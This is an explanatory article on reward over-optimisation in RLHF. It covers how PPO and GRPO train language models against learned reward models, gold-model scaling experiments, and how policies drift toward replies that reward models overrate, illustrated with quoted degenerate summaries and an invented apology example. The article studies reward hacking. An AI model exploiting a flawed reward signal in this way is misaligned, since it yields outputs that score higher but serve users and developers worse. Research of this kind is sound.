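# Reward over-optimisation under PPO in subjective domains: why higher reward-model scores need not mean better outputs

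## How PPO trains a language model on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for producing one. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which of the two is better, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The algorithm most closely tied to RLHF's early success is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

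The reward model's score is a prediction of what people would prefer. Past some point, training can keep raising the score while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

### Subjective domains

A language model might be asked to summarise a personal post in two sentences. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) uses a real post as a sample. Its writer is 22, has been with a girlfriend for five years and has fallen for a friend. The girlfriend has made the writer admit it, the couple are spending a week apart, and the writer wants the feelings for the friend to go away.

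A program can check the answer to a mathematics question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code can extract the final number from the reply, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. A program can also test a submitted function by running it on known inputs and checking the outputs. No similar check exists for the summary. A program can count its words, but it cannot determine whether leaving out the girlfriend's discovery makes the summary misleading, or whether the writer's desperation belongs in it.

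A subjective domain is a kind of task where quality is a matter of human judgment and no program can check it. These judgments aren't arbitrary, since nearly every reader would agree that a summary that invents a divorce is worse than one that doesn't, but a person has to read the summary to make them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose summarisation partly for this reason in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, and critics had found that it correlates poorly with human judgment. The team judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the original post to someone who reads only the summary.

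### Fine-tuning and the reward model

Training starts from a model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a large body of text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers first train it to predict the next token in examples that people wrote. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, and filtered them down to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

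The fine-tuned model can write a summary, but its training objective is crude. Stiennon and colleagues point out that next-token prediction does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also rewards the model for imitating the poor summaries in the data along with the good ones. Training on human preferences is meant to correct both problems.

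PPO training starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model. PPO changes one copy, called the policy. The other stays frozen as the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy has drifted. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model is a probability distribution over replies to a prompt.

The reward model usually starts from the fine-tuned model too. Developers add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a reply into one number. They then train it on comparisons, each consisting of two summaries of the same post and a record of which one a human rater chose. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.

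To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It treats each item as having a hidden strength and each choice as a noisy sign of which strength is greater. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

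loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Huang and colleagues report scores for several summaries of the post about the girlfriend. The poster's own summary, which covers the long relationship, the new love and the confession, scored −1.66. A one-sentence summary from a fine-tuned model, which mentions only unwanted feelings for a friend, scored −3.42. Under the formula, the difference of 1.76 gives a probability of about 0.85 that a rater would pick the poster's version. If this pair had been in the training data, the loss would have been 0.16 if the rater had picked the poster's version and 1.92 if the rater had picked the other. In the second case, training would have moved the two scores towards each other.

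The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would leave the probability at 0.85, so a score of −1.66 does not by itself mean that the summary is bad. The loss also does not determine how scores for one post compare with scores for another, because raters only compared replies to the same post. Developers have to set the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

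### One PPO update

PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from any point in an unfinished reply. Stiennon and colleagues initialised the value function with the reward model's weights. They kept the value function separate from the policy because early updates to a shared network could have damaged the policy's language ability.

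Each PPO update begins by sampling a batch of outputs from the current policy. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a batch holds 512 summaries of up to 53 tokens each. The program stores the probability that the policy gave each token when sampling it.

The reward model then gives each finished summary a single score rather than scoring each word. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end marker gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model has learned to produce meaningful scores only at that marker.

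Next comes the advantage, a measure of how much better a reply did than expected. A raw score of 2 says little on its own. If the policy's summaries of this post usually score 1, then 2 is good news and the update should make that summary more likely; if they usually score 3, it should do the reverse. The value function supplies the expectation, and it does so token by token. For the token at position t, the surprise is

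δ(t) = reward(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

where V(t) is the forecast before the token and V(t+1) the forecast after it. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.8 and rises to 1.4 once the summary mentions the confession. That token then has a surprise of 0.6, although the score itself arrives only at the end. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, adds up the surprises from a token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

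A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95. PPO trains the value function alongside the policy by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns estimated from the batch.

What remains is to change the policy's weights. Sampling is expensive, so developers would like to take several training steps on one batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain objective often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy compares the policy with the recent version of itself that wrote the batch. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under that recent version. For each token PPO maximises

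min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Both teams used ε = 0.2.

If the policy gave the word "girlfriend" a probability of 0.10 when it sampled it, and the advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token adds nothing more to the update. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.08. The minimum in the formula means that clipping only limits movement in the direction the advantage favours. Because all tokens share the same weights, an update that suits other tokens may lower this one's probability, perhaps to 0.07, despite a positive advantage. The unclipped term then applies, and training pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move further, but the probability can still end up outside the range. *Clipping-Free Policy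 Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to trust-region methods, which are older techniques that limit each step but need more computation.

Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch, then discard it and sample again from the updated policy. Their full run covers a million summaries, or about 1,950 batches.

### The KL penalty

So far the reward has been the reward model's score. In practice developers subtract a charge for drifting away from the reference model. The full reward is

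R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to reply y, and β sets how heavily drift from the reference model is penalised. If the policy has made a summary 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log ratio is about 3.0. With β at 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues use, the penalty is 0.15 points of score. The log ratio of a whole reply is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the program can penalise each token separately and add the reward model's score at the last one. It then uses these per-token rewards to calculate the advantages.

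For a single reply the log ratio can be negative, when the policy has made that reply less likely. Its average over replies drawn from the policy cannot be. That average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over replies y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The average is over the policy's replies, not the reference model's, so the penalty is large when the policy often produces something the reference model would almost never write, but small when the policy has merely stopped producing something the reference model would write.

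Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it is meant to keep replies similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The formula also fixes what training is aiming at. Lambert derives the policy that would maximise the penalised reward exactly:

best π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

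The formula reweights the reference model's probability for each reply by the exponential of that reply's score divided by β. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The reweighting can be severe. For the two summaries above, a score difference of 1.76 at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one by about e³⁵, which is more than 10¹⁵. PPO moves the policy towards the reweighted distribution but may not reach it.

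Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but clipping limits each step relative to the policy that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from a fixed reference model. A token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten successive batches, staying within the clipping range every time, and end up about six times as high as it began. The KL penalty takes all of this accumulated change into account, which clipping does not measure.

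The term "KL penalty" can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also used it in the original PPO paper, for an alternative to clipping that they tried. Their penalty measured distance from the previous policy, so it limited step size. Lambert notes that developers often take only one gradient step per batch when training language models. The policy being updated is then still identical to the one that generated the batch, so clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty against the reference model restrains the policy.

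### GRPO and its relatives

Many systems from 2025 and 2026 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with it.

GRPO drops the value function, which in PPO is a further large network to store and train. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the average score of the group takes the place of the forecast:

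advantage of reply i = (score of reply i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four summaries of the post score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the best summary gets an advantage of 1.60 and the worst −1.07. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage, so GRPO lacks PPO's per-token estimate of which words contributed to the score. It keeps the clipped ratio and, in its standard form, a KL term, which developers add directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Work on mathematics often omits that term, as *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) do, but there a program checks the answers. Later variants change other parts of the method. Group sequence policy optimisation, for instance, computes one probability ratio for the whole reply instead of one per token.

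When a reward model trained on human comparisons scores the replies in a subjective domain, GRPO still maximises the same kind of learned score as PPO. If the reward model rates a bad summary highly, both algorithms will make that summary more likely.

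## What over-optimisation is and how it is measured

Over-optimisation, in the strict sense, is the stage of training when the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) keeps rising while true quality (what the designers want from the output) falls. Lambert writes that optimising the proxy makes the true objective "get better, then get worse".

Over-optimisation is defined by averages over many prompts, so a single bad reply with a high score doesn't establish it. The definition also concerns whether quality is rising or falling as training continues. A policy that has passed its best point may still write better replies than the reference model for a long time. A developer who compares only the start and end of training would then see an improvement and miss the decline.

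### Plateaus, overstated gains and overfitting

The scores below are invented. They show three training runs, each measured at four points.

| | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 |
| Plateau | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Overstated gain | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |

Extra training on a plateau only wastes computation, but under over-optimisation it makes the replies worse. Human raters have trouble telling a plateau from a slow decline. When they compare 805 pairs of replies, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a real fall of two points can easily go unnoticed.

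An overstated gain is less serious. Suppose that the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what follows when quality and noise both have normal distributions:

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 3 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher-scoring reply is still better on average, however high the scores go. Noise of this kind therefore cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that noise was not the only cause.

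Overfitting is a different problem from over-optimisation, although researchers sometimes use the word loosely (the summarisation team wrote that optimisation "eventually overfits"). A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that the metric is the same for both sets of examples and only the data differ. An over-optimised policy may still write summaries of unseen posts that the reward model scores highly, but those scores are an unreliable measure of quality. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The target in this case is performance on a finite sample.

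The two problems can occur together, because a policy can exploit quirks that the reward model picked up by overfitting its comparisons. Lambert describes a test for this from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The test takes little extra work, but it can't detect a bias that both halves of the data share. If the raters systematically preferred confident replies to correct ones, for example, both reward models would learn that preference.

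### Human raters and the summarisation experiments

The first clear case of over-optimisation in a subjective task came from Stiennon and colleagues, whose method for summarising Reddit posts worked well with moderate optimisation. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for human-written summaries.

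Part of the gain came from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When the team controlled for length statistically, the preference for the policies' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but raters would still have chosen the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

The team then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained PPO policies against an earlier reward model, using different values of the KL coefficient β. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

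Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters' preference for the summaries first fell short of what the reward model predicted and then dropped. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences, so policies with higher scores tended to write summaries that people liked less.

In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues show summaries written by their most heavily optimised policy. In his own summary, one poster says that he is 28, lives in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It continues with three question marks, a complaint about the effect on his fitness "both personally and academically thoght wise", and an obscene demand to change "this" policy, ending in "pls". For a post about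 a broken fridge, the policy wrote nearly the same text, with a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" the repair. As Stiennon and colleagues note, these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

This policy is an extreme case. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the main results. The failure is obvious at 250 nats, but just past the peak the replies may look normal, and it takes many comparisons to detect the drop in quality.

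Over-optimisation also occurs with scores that don't come from neural reward models. The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. When they used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, as the score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

Later work found the same rise and fall outside summarisation. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow everyday instructions, such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression, and paid crowdworkers to judge it against an older OpenAI model. PPO raised its win rate from 44% to 55%, but the win rate declined when the researchers optimised the reward further.

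Human evaluation of this kind is expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. At that price, evaluating twenty points on each of five training curves would cost $24,200, and each estimate would have an uncertainty of nearly two percentage points. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people cannot give numerical scores quickly enough to follow a policy during training, so its experiments on real preference data used GPT-4o instead of human judges.

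### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by simulating the raters. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, and treated its score as true quality. Researchers call a model used this way the gold reward model.

The gold model labelled pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as the winner. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The team held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies thus learned from the gold model's labels, as an ordinary reward model learns from those of human raters.

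The team then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. The PPO runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

The gold score rose and then fell, as human preference had in the summarisation experiments. With cheap measurements at every stage, Gao and colleagues could describe the whole curve. They wrote the formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, because KL behaves like a squared distance. If R is the gain in gold score, then

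PPO: R = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

The researchers fit the constants a and b separately for each method and reward model. A larger a means a faster gain, while b determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain.

An illustrative case for PPO is a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| d | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
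| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gain peaks at 7.4 nats and has vanished by 54.6 nats. Between those points the policy is over-optimised, even though it is still better than when training began. At 25 nats its replies are about as good as they were at 1 nat. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grow very roughly in proportion to d, so the proxy reward would be about five times as high at 25 nats as at 1.

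The PPO formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the return to zero at d = exp(a/b). For any values of a and b, the second distance is e times the first, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence in nats.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes on their data, not by deriving them from theory. The PPO formula cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The best-of-n formula was tested more strictly, since the team chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

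KL figures for PPO and best-of-n aren't comparable. Best-of-n has an exact divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 512 replies gives a KL of only 5.2 nats. PPO needs far more KL for the same improvement, and some of the drift may have nothing to do with reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found with human raters that, at a given average reward, summaries from the two methods were of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further.

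### The effects of model size and data

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. In the PPO runs, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted the results for every proxy size, while *b* fell steadily as the proxies grew. Small changes in *b* matter because it appears in an exponent. If *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the illustrative case, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and the maximum gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

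More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. The values of a and b changed too irregularly with the amount of data for the team to give a formula.

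Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain.

Two policy sizes are too few to settle whether size matters, and a more recent experiment suggests that it does in some conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model and online DPO, which updates the policy directly on a judge's choice between two fresh replies. When the judge was a language model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130,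 the 4-billion one at about step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the roughly 460-step run. With judges that gave only a verdict, the larger policies showed no early decline. These findings don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and tracked KL rather than training steps, but they make it unsafe to assume that policy size never matters.

### How much improvement the data can support

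In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach, the attainable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so letting the policy drift further does not raise the ceiling when comparisons are scarce, and collecting more comparisons does not help when the KL budget is tight. Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises very slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by 41%.

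In the proof, each possible reply in a large pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. The policy has access to the comparisons but not to the true rewards.

A KL budget of K nats limits how much reward a policy can gain because high-reward replies are rare. To beat the average, the policy has to move probability towards replies in the upper tail of the reward distribution. Raising the average reward by t standard deviations requires at least t²/2 nats of KL divergence, so t can be at most √(2K) and the gain at most σ√(2K).

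The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the data carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best reply that appears in the data and suits the prompt. There are about 2pM such replies at most, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by no more than σ√(2 log N) on average. Combining the two limits gives

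gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This ceiling applies however the developer uses the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes close to it. They take about √(2M) replies and compare each with every other, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the whole set. From the relevant replies in that set, the policy draws a random group of about exp(K) and picks the top-ranked one. This stays within the KL budget, and for large budgets the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The gain grows at the same rate when the comparisons are noisy, if the replies are ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

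The formula levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn downwards. One reason is that Aouad and colleagues describe the most that any policy could gain, while Gao and colleagues follow one policy past its best point. The proof also assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each reply at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. A policy's proxy reward then equals its true reward on average, so harder optimisation can stop helping but cannot do harm. A trained neural network has no such guarantee, and its errors can make true reward fall instead of levelling off.

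The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The team sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison site and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. They then sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, selected among them by proxy score at varying strengths, and recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any strength.

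For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak (R²), compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M. The experiment is strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

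In this test, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which applies the exponential reweighting of the ideal KL-penalised policy directly to the sampled replies. Both methods use only replies from the reference model, without training a policy. PPO changes the policy itself and can eventually produce text that would hardly ever appear among 8,192 samples from the reference model, and the reward model may be much less reliable on such text. The paper's suggestion that K should grow in step with log M therefore can't be used to set a safe number of nats for PPO. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work. About a third of their prompts concerned coding, and only 7% concerned creative writing.

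### What a gold model cannot show about human judgment

Experiments with a gold model measure how far the proxy departs from it, but not how far the gold model itself departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because raters may choose replies that only appear to do what they want, and a gold model trained on those choices scores those replies as good.

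One of their examples illustrates the gap with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n sampling produced the answer "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a much larger n, the proxy selected an answer about potholes being a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so it counts as an improvement under the experiment's definition of true quality, even though "A sponge" is the correct answer.

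Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model are especially hard to detect. If both overrate long replies, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve, and the gold curve will peak later than a curve of human ratings would. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to real raters. The gold model also learned from ordinary replies, so it may misjudge the unusual ones that a heavily optimised policy produces, and underrate some that people would like.

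People are also less consistent than a gold model. Dubois and colleagues repeated their experiment using GPT-4 for both the training comparisons and the final evaluation. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did, yet the decline in win rate disappeared. A developer relying on that result would have concluded that much longer optimisation was safe. The decline returned when they used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They suggest that human inconsistency makes the reward model worse and so contributes to over-optimisation. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with perfectly consistent labels.

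The story-writing experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories, but this does not show how well it judges stories from an optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

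The gold model also favoured policies trained with verdict-only judges over those trained with judges that reasoned first, in seven of eight matched comparisons. For two of these, Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare the best stories from each side. The gold model's ratings, on the usual Elo scale, implied that the verdict-only side should win about 69% of the time in one setting and 82% in the other. It won 17 of 40 in the first and 25 of 40 in the second. The overall rate of 52.5% is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking. The second judge was a language model from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show which stories human readers would have preferred.

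## How PPO leaves the reward model's training data behind

Gold-model experiments show where true quality starts to fall, but the curves alone do not explain why. The usual explanation is distribution shift. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score replies unlike those it was trained on, and its scores become less reliable.

1. Developers train the reward model on comparisons of replies from earlier models.
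2. The reward model makes larger errors on kinds of reply that were rare in those comparisons.
3. PPO learns from replies that the current policy writes, and the policy moves further from the earlier models as training continues.
4. Updates favour replies that the reward model scores too high over replies that it scores too low.
5. The average error on the policy's replies therefore grows during training, in the direction of scores that are too high.

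Developers commonly train reward models on replies from earlier models. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used 278,496 pairs of replies sampled from the fine-tuned model before PPO began. PPO then updates the policy, so only the first batch of replies comes from the same model as the comparisons. The data would not come only from earlier models if developers kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's replies, but this takes more of the raters' time.

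Reward models may make larger errors where training data are scarce, but this is an empirical question. The training loss depends only on replies in the comparisons, so nothing in training corrects errors in how the network extrapolates to other replies. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites an early study by Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that reward models can be unreliable outside their training distribution. High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule this out, because those comparisons usually come from the same models as the training set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy on public benchmarks can mislead for a similar reason, because it is measured on other models' outputs, while during RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own. Errors would not be larger where data are scarce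 if the reward model had learned the raters' actual standards, and not just features that accompany good replies in the data.

PPO samples from the current policy, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, its divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But a policy can diverge without writing anything unfamiliar. If the starting policy writes a clear, faithful summary one time in ten, a policy that always writes one diverges from it by at least 2.3 nats. Yet at that rate, a dataset as large as Ackermann's would contain more than 50,000 such summaries. Divergence is a problem only when it leads to replies that the reward model's training comparisons barely cover.

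### How an overrated reply becomes a habit

Any error in a reply's score carries over into its advantage and then into the update. If the reward model scores a summary 2 when it deserves 1, PPO updates the policy as if the summary deserved 2.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an error of this sort, in which a reward model inadvertently learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. An invented example shows how training could then make apologies more common. It sorts summaries of the post about the girlfriend into four kinds. An apologetic summary ends by saying sorry for the long story, and a blunt one states that the girlfriend forced the confession.

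| Kind of summary | True quality | Score | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | −1 | −1 | 40% |
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Apologetic | 0 | 2 | 1% |
| Blunt | 2 | 0 | 1% |

Each round of training multiplies a kind's share by e to the power of its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is a simplification of PPO, which would need many batches to make changes this large.

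| Round | Garbled | Plain | Apologetic | Blunt | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58% | 1% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 87.2% | 4.1% | 0.55% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 87.5% | 11.2% | 0.20% | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 74.1% | 25.7% | 0.06% | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 0.02% | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 28.1% | 71.9% | 0.003% | 1.72 | 0.28 |

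At the start, the reward model scores 98% of the summaries exactly right, and its two errors cancel out, so the average score equals the average quality. The first round brings a large and mostly real improvement, because garbled summaries nearly disappear.

By the end of the second round, the average score is 1.09, above the score of a plain summary. Plain summaries now have a negative advantage, although the reward model scores them correctly, so training shifts probability from them to apologies. From this point, the average quality falls while the average score keeps rising.

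The blunt summaries, the best of the four kinds, disappear early. A batch of 512 contains about five at the start, but after three rounds only about 28% of batches contain any, and after five rounds fewer than 2% do. The reward model is frozen, so any blunt summaries that do appear still score 0. Even if the developers asked people for fresh comparisons at that stage, the raters would hardly ever see a blunt summary to vote for. The positive and negative errors that cancelled at the start stop cancelling because the policy has almost stopped writing the replies with negative errors.

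In a real policy the habit also spreads from one prompt to another, because all replies depend on the same weights. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive a formula for this in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a policy that represents each reply y by a vector of features φ(y). The policy turns a number for each reply, its logit, into a probability. Under training the logit changes at the rate

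Σ over replies z of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where π(z) is the probability of reply z, A(z) its advantage, and the last factor measures how similar the two replies' features are. A common reply with a positive advantage raises the logit of every reply that resembles it. One lucky apology can thus make other apologies likelier, including some that the policy has not yet sampled.

By the same analysis, updates generally favour an overrated reply only if it scores above the policy's starting average. The average only rises in this setting, so a reply that starts below it keeps a negative advantage and generally does not gain probability. Overrating such a reply therefore usually does no harm. In the example, if the reward model gave garbled summaries −0.5 instead of −1, the policy would still stop producing them.

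Errors on very improbable replies also matter little at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if the wrongly scored replies start out rare enough, the policy stays close to the one correct scores would have produced. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and scores are wrong by at most 1 point, the proof guarantees that the two policies stay within 1% of each other (in total variation distance) only when those replies have a combined starting probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, or about one in 24 billion for two units. The policies may still stay close above these limits, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

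Some reward-model errors help the policy. In one of their simulations, the best reply had a true reward of 1, a mediocre reply 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy was initially more likely to produce the mediocre reply than the best one. With correct scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre reply and stalled there, but when that reply was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

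The premise should therefore be that updates favour overrated replies that score above the policy's current average and that the policy already produces often enough to matter. Shang and colleagues tested part of this by training four small language models against 13 reward models each. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse replies still score below the policy's average. The adjusted version was usually better at predicting which reward models would lead to improvement, as the theory implies. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so much of what makes a reward model safe to optimise remains unexplained.

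### Errors that shrink a gain and errors that reverse it

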